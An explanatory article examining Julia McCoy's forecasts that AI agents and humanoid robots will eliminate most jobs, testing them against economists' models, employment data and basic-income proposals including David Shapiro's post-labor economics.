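# Julia McCoy's claims of mass job displacement and a post-labor economy

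## Julia McCoy's forecast that AI and robots will take most jobs

Julia McCoy is an American entrepreneur and YouTuber who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and humanoid robots will soon do most of the work people are now paid to do. She came to the subject from marketing. Her agency, Express Writers, had about 100 people writing web articles meant to rank high in Google's search results and took in more than a million dollars a year. She sold it in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

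McCoy describes the sale as foresight. In February 2026 she told Povolni on the podcast Headsmack (in the episode *Julia McCoy / Founder. Ai Leader. World’s First 100K YouTube AI Clone*) that Joe Pulizzi, a prominent figure in content marketing, had commented on one of her articles in 2017 that he expected all human writing to disappear by 2020. She spent the next few years testing automatic writing programs to prove him wrong, and they were bad enough that she could. Then she saw the text that early GPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT, could produce. In 2021 she was still publicly calling AI writing garbage, but by her account she had a gut feeling that she should sell.

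Her public conversion came later. She disliked ChatGPT for its first six months, and Qwoted's *Julia McCoy*, a promotional profile, says she was known as the "anti-AI writer" for much of 2022. She then found Content at Scale, a program that chained several language models together to produce long articles. She wrote its founder a marketing plan in a weekend, got a job there the following week and rose to president. She left in 2024 after a dispute with the founder. She argued that a $200 product built on other companies' models could not last once those models did the same job for $20 a month. Late that year she started First Movers, which trains people to use AI and installs AI systems in businesses.

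Most viewers now know McCoy through an AI clone. Her YouTube channel introduced the clone, "Dr. McCoy", in December 2024, and it began presenting her videos the following month. It combines a synthetic video likeness with a copy of her voice, and the channel is open about its use. Many subscribers left at first, and the audience began to recover only in July 2025. By the end of June 2026, CreatorDB's *@juliamccoy* (2026), a page of channel statistics, listed 301,000 subscribers and more than seven uploads a week. McCoy told Povolni that she picks the topic, Anthropic's chatbot Claude writes the script from a store of her most popular material, and she makes a few edits before a human production team takes over. Some of the wording on the channel is therefore Claude's, though the claims are published under McCoy's name.

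### The argument in four steps

McCoy predicts that machines will take over most work, first in offices and later in manual jobs. Wages will then stop supporting most households, she argues, so some other income will have to replace them. She usually proposes a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement. She expects the people and businesses that adopt AI before others to fare best.

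AI in Higher Ed's *Humanoids Set to Add $24 Trillion to Economy* (2024), an AI-assisted summary of one of McCoy's videos, describes a future in which robots take most jobs and people live on a universal basic income (UBI) funded by the robots' profits. McCoy calls this a post-labor economy, in which machines do most production and wages are no longer most people's main income. According to the summary, she also warned in the video that the economy could collapse during the transition.

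The later steps of McCoy's argument depend on her forecast of job losses. If machines take only some of the work, or take it slowly, wages will continue to support most people and nobody will have to rush. McCoy has attached dates to the forecast.

### The timetable

McCoy's forecast for office jobs relies on AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent might read an email, look up the customer, draft a reply and book a call. Her forecast for physical jobs relies on humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body and are built for places designed for people. Both forecasts also rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI.

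In *How AI and Robotics Are Transforming Blue-Collar Jobs*, a video from September 2024, McCoy (2024) argued that office work will be automated before the trades because it often consists of repetitive steps on data, whereas a builder or a plumber needs dexterity and has to improvise. The law is another obstacle, since only a human can hold a plumber's license. She expected full automation of the trades to "take a while", but far less than the 50 to 80 years that others might suppose, and she expected people to oversee the robots for some time. One of her examples, a robot-run burger restaurant in Pasadena, slightly undercut her enthusiasm. After praising it, she looked at its website and found that it had paused operations because the building's air conditioning had failed in the heat.

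McCoy's *Scary Prediction*, an undated blog post that places 2030 "six short years away", has a billion lost jobs in its title, but its text cites a 2017 study by the consultancy McKinsey that, she wrote, predicted AI would displace 800 million jobs by 2030. Another post on the same blog, *Beat The Scarcity Trap in a Post-AGI World*, gives the McKinsey figure as "up to" 800 million workers who "could" lose their jobs. *Scary Prediction* presents that upper bound as a prediction, and its title adds another 200 million.

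McCoy gave her most specific deadlines in early 2025, when her podcast *AI, AGI & The Future of Work* (2025) carried audio versions of the channel's videos.

| Forecast | Due | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| HR and administrative roles gone | 2025 | McCoy, March 7, 2025 |
| Human managers oversee AI "employees" in Fortune 500 companies | 2025 | McCoy, February 23, 2025 |
| All administrative jobs could vanish | 2026 | McCoy, February 25, 2025 |
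| Utility robots on sale for $2,000 | 2026 | McCoy, February 23, 2025 |
| AI crosses the threshold of superintelligence | 2027 | McCoy, February 23, 2025 |
| A basic income and shared ownership of machines, after three phases of disruption | 2035 | McCoy, March 14, 2025 |
| All human work could vanish | 2100, or some 40 years sooner | McCoy, March 7, 2025 |

These lines come from promotional episode descriptions, which shorten a video and probably make its claims sound stronger. A podcast episode can also appear well after the video it repeats. For example, the March 7 description warns that every HR job could vanish "by next year (yes, 2025)", which only makes sense in 2024, but it also discusses an executive order that President Trump signed in 2025. The order of the predicted events is better supported than the exact wording of the predictions. Video Highlight's *The Next 3 Years of AI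 Agents*, a machine-made summary of one of the clone's videos, gives the same order, with teams of cooperating agents in 2025, robots in workplaces in 2026 and AI that improves itself in 2027.

### Why a cliff and not a slope

McCoy calls the sudden loss of office jobs the "automation cliff". The speed she predicts separates her from the many people who expect AI to change work over a generation.

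Part of her reasoning is about cost. In the video that Video Highlight summarizes, an agent named Nova researched a topic and wrote an article about it in four minutes, a job that used to take four hours. Such software costs almost nothing to copy, so once an agent can run an entire workflow, every employer with that workflow can get it at about the same time, and any that decline must compete with employers that use it. McCoy told Povolni that a full-time salary makes no sense next to a tool that costs $20 a month.

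McCoy's argument about how fast the technology will improve relies on three technical ideas. Scaling laws describe the measured pattern that a model's performance improves predictably as its developers add computing power and data. Inference-time compute means letting a model use more computation on a question before it answers, which improves the answer without retraining the model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which usually gives a small model that is cheap to run much of the skill of a large one. McCoy makes a stronger claim for distillation, presenting it as AIs teaching smarter successors. The usual effect still matters to her forecast, because a sudden drop in employment would require AI that is cheap to run. She says the three will combine into a feedback loop by 2027, when AI begins to do the research that produces better AI.

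All of this explains how quickly an office could hand its work to agents, but it assumes that the office will do so. A company first has to find out which tasks it can trust an agent with, connect the agent to its records, check the output and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Better models make some of that easier, but scaling laws don't predict how long a firm will take to reorganize.

### How much work is left for people

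McCoy's statements conflict on how many jobs AI will take. On February 20, 2025, she called creativity, empathy and strategy "irreplaceable", but in the description of March 7, AI is "coming for ALL our jobs". *Scary Prediction* contains both views on one page. Its title refers to a billion lost jobs, but a heading calls AI "Not a Job Terminator", and the page makes the familiar argument that new technology creates jobs as it destroys them. McCoy lists content creation among the openings there. By February 2026, she was advising Povolni's listeners to learn how to "never hire another copywriter again".

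McCoy's forecasts about robots also vary. In *How the Humanoid Robot Economy Shapes Global Markets*, she cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that humanoids could cut the US manufacturing payroll from about $785 billion to $390 billion, but she also expects them to create work for the people who build and maintain them. Her forecast is much starker in a video description that appears in Lifeboat's *Universal Productivity Dividend*, where she predicts "total job automation" leading to mass unemployment.

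The statements conflict less if they refer to different time periods. People might keep the work that needs judgment or warmth for a few decades and lose it later. The March 7 description allows for this, since it puts the end of all human work as late as 2100. The word "irreplaceable" is harder to reconcile with this reading, as is the advice in *Beat The Scarcity Trap* to move into jobs that need "uniquely human skills like empathy and creativity". The difference matters because if some kinds of work stay human for good, people can keep earning wages from them, and the case for replacing wages altogether is weaker.

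Her dates for AGI are no more settled. One description, dated February 25, 2025, reports that experts expect AGI by 2027 or sooner, but also contains the line "AGI is already here". Both can be true under different definitions of AGI, but it is hard to hold anyone to a forecast that can come true under one definition and fail under another. The job forecasts are easier to check because anyone can see whether an occupation still exists.

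### The office jobs that did not go

McCoy's forecast about HR and administrative jobs in 2025 failed, and she has conceded most of this. When Povolni asked her in February 2026 what she now saw coming, she said she had expected administrative jobs to go the year before "and that's not happened", adding, "We still have so many admin jobs open." She deserves some credit for raising this without being pressed.

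McCoy remembered her forecast as slightly milder than it was. She recalled expecting "most" administrative tasks to go, but the forecast in the episode descriptions covered all administrative jobs and 100% of HR jobs. She did not mention HR, but HR departments also still existed after 2025. The version with a 2026 deadline has only weeks left and is also failing. A prediction that occupations will disappear entirely is easy to refute, though, and AI may have reduced employment in these occupations without eliminating them. Her remark about open jobs does not rule that out.

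McCoy blames slow adoption. She cited McKinsey again, this time for its finding that only 1 to 8% of businesses are mature in their use of AI, and said the problem "will always be human adaption", a struggle she expects to last "probably decades". This is a bigger concession than the first, because if adoption takes decades, job losses would be gradual rather than sudden. Employers would cut many jobs by not refilling them, and workers would have years to change course. McCoy did not draw that conclusion. She moved the prediction to marketing, where she now expects many jobs either to disappear or to become AI-assisted.

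Besides human reluctance, another explanation is that in 2025 the agents were often not good enough. In McCoy's own experience, her clone hallucinated repeatedly when it ran live on the talk show *Dr. Phil*. She complained that other channels praise agent workflows that fail at the last step, because the presenters never tried them in a business. First Movers built sales chatbots and found that they do not close expensive contracts, because buyers want to deal with a person. Her video team grew from one person to five as the clone's output increased, and she said "we basically put jobs out there in the economy because of AI". One small company proves little about the labor market, but McCoy had set out to automate everything she could at hers.

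Agents have improved a great deal since then, and offices now have access to far more capability than they use, so her explanation is more plausible for 2026 than it was for 2025. Similarly, Pulizzi's old prediction was wrong about 2020 but looked much better once ChatGPT arrived.

In the same interview, McCoy said that most of her viewers had not yet noticed that she is "not really an AGI utopian anymore". She said she had believed in a golden future two years earlier. *Beat The Scarcity Trap* had called fears that AGI could threaten humanity or serve as a tool of population control "myths and misconceptions", but by 2026 she considered the danger to humanity a real question. She also asserted, without sound evidence, that the people behind the technology believe in total surveillance and depopulation. She still forecast that machines will take the work, but she had changed her view of how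 soon this would happen and whether people should look forward to it.

### Robots in factories and homes

McCoy forecast a utility robot priced at $2,000 in 2026. Neo, the best-known humanoid robot for the home, went on pre-order in October 2025. *Not even blue-collar jobs are safe from automation* (Coacci, 2025) reported a $200 deposit, delivery expected in 2026 and a price of $20,000, which is ten times McCoy's figure. A simpler device could fit the loose phrase "utility robot", but a cheap machine that does one chore would not displace many workers, and the forecast is only of interest for what it implies about labor.

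Her boldest claims concern car factories. She told Povolni that robots from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, were "installing all the car parts" in BMWs, that they were moving to other brands, including Mercedes, and that a shipment of 100,000 was on its way to BMW that week. She may have exaggerated the last number for effect. BMW described a far smaller operation. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March 2025, a Figure robot at the company's South Carolina plant operated only in off-hours, when it practiced picking up parts and placing them in the body shop. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had spoken the month before of a "fleet" already at work there, so McCoy was exaggerating publicity that Figure had already inflated.

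Fortune's report was ten months old when she spoke, and Figure may well have expanded its work by then. Anything near 100,000 machines is hard to believe, though. In July 2026, Dittmann (2026) reported in *Are AI-powered robots German carmaker BMW's future?* on a pilot project with two humanoid robots at BMW's Leipzig factory.

Dittmann notes that the two robots in Leipzig can learn new movements and adapt to different environments, which traditional industrial robots cannot. McCoy had identified adaptability as a weakness in 2024, alongside dexterity and problem solving, so this is progress on one of them. The pilot is still modest compared with her picture of robots fitting every part of a car, since its robots are meant to support workers with repetitive tasks. Small error rates also matter more in a factory than in a demonstration. If a robot handled 1,000 parts in a shift and fumbled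 one in every hundred, someone would have to deal with ten fumbled parts.

Safety also limits the number of humanoid robots in use. OODA Loop's *2026 and the Rise of Humanoid Robots* notes that machines such as Digit, an Agility Robotics humanoid that can do some tasks on its own, often work in areas separate from human colleagues. McCoy imagines that in "a couple of years" people will walk down the street beside robots and think nothing of it. For 2027, she forecasts only that factories will have a lot more of them, and a few dozen pilot projects the size of Leipzig's would arguably be enough.

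## Economists' objections and the case on her side

Economists' main objection to the general claim that AI will take most jobs also applies to McCoy's version, though they do not address her directly. A machine that can do a person's tasks does not necessarily reduce the demand for workers, because cheaper production changes what customers buy and what work there is to do. A few economists reach conclusions close to McCoy's, though they are more concerned with wages than with the number of jobs.

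### How automation changes the demand for labor

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. When machines take over a task, employers need less labor for it (the displacement effect). The product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, which increases the demand for people in tasks that machines cannot do. New tasks also appear in which people have the advantage, and this "reinstatement effect" always raises the demand for labor. Employment can rise or fall, depending on which effects are larger.

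Suppose an agency spends ten hours of human work on each market report and AI takes over five of them. If the lower price leads clients to order twice as many reports, the agency needs as many hours as before. If they order 50% more, it needs 25% fewer hours. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was hopeful in May 2026, saying that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and get about ten times as much done (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times as much, which is easier to imagine for software than for payroll. Checkout kiosks do not lead shoppers to buy four times as many groceries, so a store can need fewer workers after installing them. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of four kiosks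 that replace four cashiers and need one employee to watch them.

New tasks have offset much of this displacement in the past. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But Acemoglu and Restrepo analyzed industry data for the three decades before their paper and attributed slower employment growth to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. These trends were hurting workers well before ChatGPT, so nobody can assume that new jobs will arrive in time.

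Counting tasks also leaves out what happens to pay. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of American clerk whose routine work looked equally easy to computerize 40 years ago. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose 39% and their numbers fell 32%, since fewer people could do the remaining work. Scanners and inventory systems took over the hard part of inventory clerks' work, which was tracking and pricing. Almost anyone could do the remaining counting and stocking, so employment grew 175% and wages fell 13%.

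Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured an occupation's expertise by how specialized the vocabulary was in its task descriptions. When expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall.

This complicates McCoy's forecast that administrative jobs will vanish. If AI takes over the hardest part of office work, the number of administrators could grow while their pay falls, and a count of job openings would look reassuring. Autor and Thompson also warn that new expertise usually benefits different people from those who lost the old kind, and that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising after factories put the handloom weavers out of work. They also consider a future in which machines make human expertise economically worthless.

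### Why jobs can survive while wages collapse

Economists often answer predictions of mass unemployment with comparative advantage, which means being the producer who gives up least of other output to make something. A person can have it even against a machine that is better at everything. Imagine an AI, with a robot body for the care work, and a person who can each spend an hour on one of two things:

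| | Reports in an hour | Care visits in an hour | Reports given up per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is far better at both making visits and writing reports, but it gives up two reports for every visit it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. More therefore gets done when the person makes the visits and the AI writes the reports, so the person still has a job.

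But the job could pay very little. If the AI costs $10 an hour and makes 50 visits in that time, each visit costs 20 cents. A customer who is indifferent between the AI and a person won't pay the person more than that, so a person who makes two visits an hour can earn at most 40 cents. Writing reports would pay even less, at 10 cents an hour.

The result depends heavily on the price of AI. If computing power were so scarce that an AI hour cost $1,000, a visit would cost $20 and the person could earn $40 an hour. The result also depends on customers not caring whether a human or an AI does the work, because someone who wants a human carer will pay extra for one. McCoy stresses how cheap the tools are, but that is a better argument for falling wages than for her usual conclusion that the jobs will disappear.

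Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, makes the same objection to comparative advantage and sets out why wages might fall so far. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labor (L) and capital such as machines and buildings (K):

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more unit of labor adds, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Since a is less than 1, adding labor lowers the wage if nothing else changes. Barnett defines AGI more broadly than most people do, as technology that can replace human workers in all tasks, including physical ones. Deploying it widely would be like adding an enormous number of workers.

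If a is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, a tenfold increase in labor with no change in capital cuts the wage to about 40% of its old level. If capital also grows tenfold, and a and b add up to 1, the wage doesn't change. But investment cannot multiply land, and a fixed input like this makes a and b add up to less than 1. If b is 0.3, a tenfold increase in both labor and capital still cuts the wage by about a fifth.

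Better technology raises A and pushes wages back up. Barnett thinks this could keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives, but he expects innovation to slow eventually as it nears physical limits, while AGIs keep competing with people for land and energy. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, a much slower timetable than McCoy's. He calls these figures guesses, and they cover only wages, since people could live on other income.

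Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) offers a closer parallel to her automation cliff. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Automation starts with the simplest tasks and moves up the ranking. Production needs all of the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for another, so the scarcer kind of worker, human or machine, commands the higher price.

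Suppose an economy's machines can do four times as much work as its people. When machines can handle 60% of tasks, people have the other 40% to themselves and are spread thinly across them, which keeps wages high. At 80%, people and machines are spread equally thinly. Past that point there are more people than the remaining tasks need, so some must do work that machines also do, and competition brings everyone's pay down to what a machine would earn. Building more machines raises this threshold, which would be 90% if machines could do nine times as much work as people. Wages therefore depend on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation.

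Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five. In both cases the economy grew far faster than usual, but wages collapsed as automation neared completion. Under other assumptions, wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. They can also keep rising if society reserves enough work for people, such as the work of priests and judges. In another scenario, which fits McCoy's expectation that office jobs will disappear first, a burst of automation takes over intellectual work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse there too, but recover once investment catches up, so households would need temporary help rather than a permanent replacement for their wages.

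### Speed and new jobs

Tawil divides this debate into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor within roughly a decade. The patient expect the change to take several decades or longer, and the excited expect AI to create more opportunities for people than it removes. The camps disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, and how much new work it will create.

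In early 2025 McCoy was plainly among the alarmed, but her later remark about decades of slow adoption is closer to the patient view.

Each side can cite test results. On 220 professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that would take a person days, the best system as of March 2026 matched the human standard on only 4.17% of projects. Long projects give an AI more chances to make mistakes, and a client cannot use a job that is only mostly finished. Both results predate several stronger models, so the Remote Labor Index result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

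Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) modeled the effects of automation on US jobs in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey Global Institute report. In their model, automation removes demand for the equivalent of about 36 million jobs over the next decade, while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. Much of the change happens within occupations, so they estimate that about 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, may need to change occupations. That estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much it reduces their demand for labor.

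The net gain is small compared with the two figures that produce it, and a modest error in either would turn it into a loss. The gains would also go to different people. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the bottom two fifths of the wage distribution, notably in office support, while about 60% of the growing employment is in the top two fifths. Only one in seven of the workers who have to change jobs could do so with little or no retraining. McCoy has repeatedly cited McKinsey to support her case, but its latest work describes a decade of difficult job changes in an economy that still has plenty of jobs.

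### Employment so far

American unemployment figures show little sign of mass job loss. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, divides workers into fifths by how exposed their occupations are to AI. Since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, the rise should be clearly larger in the most exposed fifth.

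Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar result in July 2026 by looking at which tasks people use Claude to automate. He found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many such tasks, and he does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg presents McCrory's assessment as a refutation of that warning, but most of the period it covers is still to come.

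Limited use of AI partly explains why the labor market has stayed calm. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20% of firms use AI and only 5% report any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. The unemployment rate also doesn't capture people who settle for worse jobs, which matters if the damage will appear in wages.

The evidence for displacement is stronger for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and occupation. In the November 2025 version that Tawil cites, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers since ChatGPT came out. Employment of older customer service agents and software developers held steady or grew. Employers seem to have hired fewer beginners without dismissing many experienced staff, and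 HR executives likewise report that AI has mainly led to merged roles and unfilled vacancies.

SIEPR notes that there are other explanations for the decline, which began around 2022, when AI could do very little office work. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates sharply, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work had made beginners harder to train. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such influences, the decline did not become noticeable until 2024. That removes the earliest part of the effect but makes AI a more believable cause of the rest, since by 2024 the models were much better and more firms used them.

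An older forecast gives some idea of how well predictions like McCoy's hold up. In 2017, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares Frey and Osborne's risk scores with what happened in 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024.

| Risk in the 2017 forecast | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
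|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The forecast identified vulnerable occupations better than this table suggests. The averages count every occupation equally, however small, and employment of fashion and other models grew by 131%. Without them, the high-risk group shrank by about 6%. Employment of telemarketers, whose work Frey and Osborne had considered almost certain to be automatable, fell by 51%. But far fewer than 47% of jobs disappeared. The wage figures overstate the real gains, because consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over the same years.

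Broady and colleagues also looked at the occupations where Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, is most useful. Employment in these occupations grew by about 4% between 2019 and 2024, while employment in those where Copilot is least useful fell slightly. The pandemic affected all of these numbers, and the data stop before AI agents came into wide use.

Call centers are a harder test for the skeptics, since answering customers' questions is close to what chatbots were built for. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any previous quarter since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to rise and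 fall with other office employment, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing. Only 10.8% of call center workers there who move on reach better-paid fields such as technical support or software, and half end up in other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Yet in the Philippines, a center of the industry, outsourcing employment was still growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts it at about 1.9 million people in 2025. That figure covers information technology and other business services as well as call centers, so it does not contradict Revelio's. AI may also be helping to move work to cheaper countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade across borders when language is not an obstacle. The magazine also cites earlier research in which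 automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. But relocation cannot explain a worldwide decline. Call centers are probably a real case of displacement by AI, though the decline has been gradual, at 5.3% in nearly three years.

### If AI can do whole jobs

These figures come from a period when AI could do parts of most jobs but very few entire jobs, so they are weak evidence about the effects of systems that could do everything an office worker does. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise with automation for a long time before they collapse, so one would expect a healthy labor market at first whether or not a collapse is coming.

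In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, will exist before 2028. They also expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

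Their main evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even in their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was under 4%. METR would not be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecasters warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors. Still, McCoy's claim that AI would begin to improve itself by 2027 now has the support of serious forecasters, which it largely lacked when she made it.

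Slow adoption could still delay layoffs, but much of that delay comes from fitting a tool that does only part of a job into a human workflow. An AI that could join a company as a remote employee and learn the job from its colleagues would require far less reorganization, so companies may adopt it faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

Even then, robots would have to catch up before machines could do most work of every kind. Meanwhile, people who lost office jobs would look for work in care, construction and other physical occupations, which could lower wages there long before robots could do those jobs.

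## Replacing wages: basic income and David Shapiro's post-labor economics

If wages collapsed, households would need another source of income, even if many jobs survived. McCoy has proposed several since 2024, most of them versions of a universal basic income (UBI). She draws heavily on David Shapiro, a fellow YouTuber with a fuller theory of how people could live in an economy that no longer needs their labor.

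### From robot profits to a national fund

McCoy took up the subject in July 2024. In the description of her video *Will UBI Solve AI Job Disruption?* (2024), she conceded that nobody had made a UBI work on a wide scale. She thought one might become necessary within a decade, when production would no longer depend on people. By September she had identified the profits of humanoid robots as a way to fund it. According to AI in Higher Ed, she expected the robots to add $24 trillion to the economy, a figure from ARK Invest.

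In another video she considered a "Universal Productivity Dividend" as an alternative to UBI. The name suggests a payment that rises with output, whereas a UBI is usually a fixed sum. In her description of the video, which Lifeboat reproduces, she doesn't say who would pay the dividend or how it would be calculated.

McCoy set out her most concrete plan in March 2025, soon after President Trump signed an order about a US sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. On *AI, AGI & The Future of Work*, she called the order "the first domino to fall" toward a UBI. She wanted the fund to invest in AI and infrastructure and pay every American a share of the returns. Her models were Alaska, which invests oil revenue and pays each resident a yearly dividend, and Norway, whose much larger oil fund helps pay for public services. Under her plan, citizens could check the payments and follow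 the fund's investments on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is very hard to alter.

An episode from the day before, which McCoy developed with an AI, imagines life on such an income by following a woman named Sarah through a day in 2030. Sarah receives a UBI and shares in the ownership of automated farms, renewable energy and AI platforms. AI helps with the gardening and teaches people whatever they want to learn, neighbors trade skills, and patients still see human doctors. McCoy conceded that this society would still have to deal with inequality.

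Only eight days later, McCoy's podcast gave 2035 as the date for such an economy, so the Sarah example may be set five years too early. Dylan Curious also reports in *Julia McCoy Podcast* that McCoy thinks an American UBI by 2035 is highly likely.

### Shapiro's theory

Shapiro worked on cloud computing systems before he quit to focus on AI. In November 2023 he published his first popular video on economics after AGI. A year later he and McCoy started a podcast, *Leaders of AI*. In November 2024 they and a guest discussed how to avoid a dystopia on the way to a post-labor economy, and in January 2025 they gave the same dates for agents, robots and superintelligence as McCoy's own channel.

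In *Post-Labor Economics Explained in 8 Minutes*, Shapiro argues that it makes no sense for employers to pay a person for a task once a machine does it better, faster, cheaper and more safely. He expects machines to overtake people in strength, dexterity, thinking and empathy, which he says are all that people have to sell as workers. He argues that new industries won't replace the lost jobs, because technology creates goods and services, and these created jobs only while people were needed to do the work. He exempts work that customers want a human to do, such as live performance, and roles where someone must be legally responsible, such as a judge.

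But most household spending comes from wages, so firms that stop paying people also lose buyers for what their machines make. Sales and tax revenue fall, and the economy slides into deflation. Shapiro calls this the "economic agency paradox". His solution starts from the three sources of household income: wages, government transfers and returns on property. If wages disappear, the other two have to replace them.

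That last step is simple accounting, and it matters even if wages only shrink. The claim that the whole economy would stall is weaker. Money that firms save on wages goes to their owners, who can spend it or build more machines. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, output grew unusually fast while wages collapsed. A slump could still happen if owners hoarded the money, but it seems at least as likely that the economy would grow while most households got poorer.

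The difference matters because Shapiro relies on self-interest to persuade the owners. He argues in *Post-Labor Economics Update* that companies will agree to share ownership because they can't sell Teslas to "a nation of bankrupts". But if Tesla gave households $100 million, they would spend nearly all of it on other companies' products. Every company would prefer the others to do the giving, so sharing ownership would probably require a law that binds all of them.

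### Property in place of pay

Shapiro lists sixteen ways for ordinary people to receive income from property, and he says each is already legal or operating somewhere. In 2024 the credit union Wright-Patt paid $6.75 million to 520,000 members, about $13 each. A cooperative store might return $50 to a member who spends $1,000. Employee stock ownership plans, in which a company puts shares into a retirement trust for its staff, can be worth much more. He also proposes that cities license residents' pooled data to AI companies and pass on the royalties.

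Some of these schemes depend on the wages they are supposed to replace, because only people with jobs can benefit from a stock plan and only people with money to spend can benefit from a rebate. Stock plans could still help during the transition, since workers who own part of a company gain something when it automates their jobs.

Shapiro's figures are too optimistic. He imagines an 18-year-old with a UBI of $1,200 a month and $3,000 a year from property, who reinvests the property income and can live comfortably without working by 33. At a return of 5% above inflation, the reinvested money would grow to about $65,000 by then and yield about $3,200 a year. Together with the UBI and the property income, that would make about $21,000 a year, after 15 years of living on $14,400 a year. Elsewhere in the essay he allows 20 to 25 years, but even after 25 years the total would be only about $25,000.

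The larger sums would have to come from public funds. In the 2026 interview *Who Owns the Automated Future?*, Shapiro suggests that companies pay part of their taxes in shares, perhaps 1% of the company each year for ten years. A national fund would hold the shares under constitutional protection so that no later government could raid it. He also wants every child to start life with some capital. Trump Accounts give $1,000 to eligible children born from 2025 through 2028. At the same 5% return, that would grow to about $2,400 by age 18.

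Shapiro's support for UBI has become firmer. In an earlier essay, *What do I mean when I say "Post-Labor Economics" anyways?*, he wrote that it might be needed as a transitional measure and hoped people would use it as seed capital. With advice from an AI, they would buy digital tokens representing small stakes in anything from a coffee shop to a solar array. In 2026 he said that some form of UBI should probably be permanent, because families take a long time to build capital. He would have cities, states and the federal government all pay a UBI, but he doesn't want it to be most of anyone's income.

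McCoy adopted Shapiro's term "post-labor economics", and her plan to make every American a shareholder through a blockchain closely resembles his tokens. But she presented the wealth fund mainly as a way to pay for a UBI, while Shapiro puts ownership first because he worries that people who live on a government payment would lack the power workers have to strike. In early 2025 McCoy was more hopeful about losing work, which she said might let people stop being "human doings".

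### The fund Trump ordered

McCoy read too much into Trump's order. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the order gave the secretaries of the treasury and commerce 90 days to develop a plan for a fund. The Conference Board's *Policy Alert* (2025) quotes its aims, which include lower taxes and economic security for future generations but not a basic income. Matt Bruenig, founder of the think tank People's Policy Project, had already proposed something much closer to McCoy's idea. As Fortune (2024) describes it, every American would own one unsellable share in a national fund and receive a "universal basic dividend".

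In the summer of 2026 the national fund was still a proposal, although the government had bought stakes in Intel, US Steel and other companies. Prospect reports that economists on the left and right object to the plan because the government runs a deficit and would have to borrow the money it invests. The fund could then distribute only the returns above the interest on that debt.

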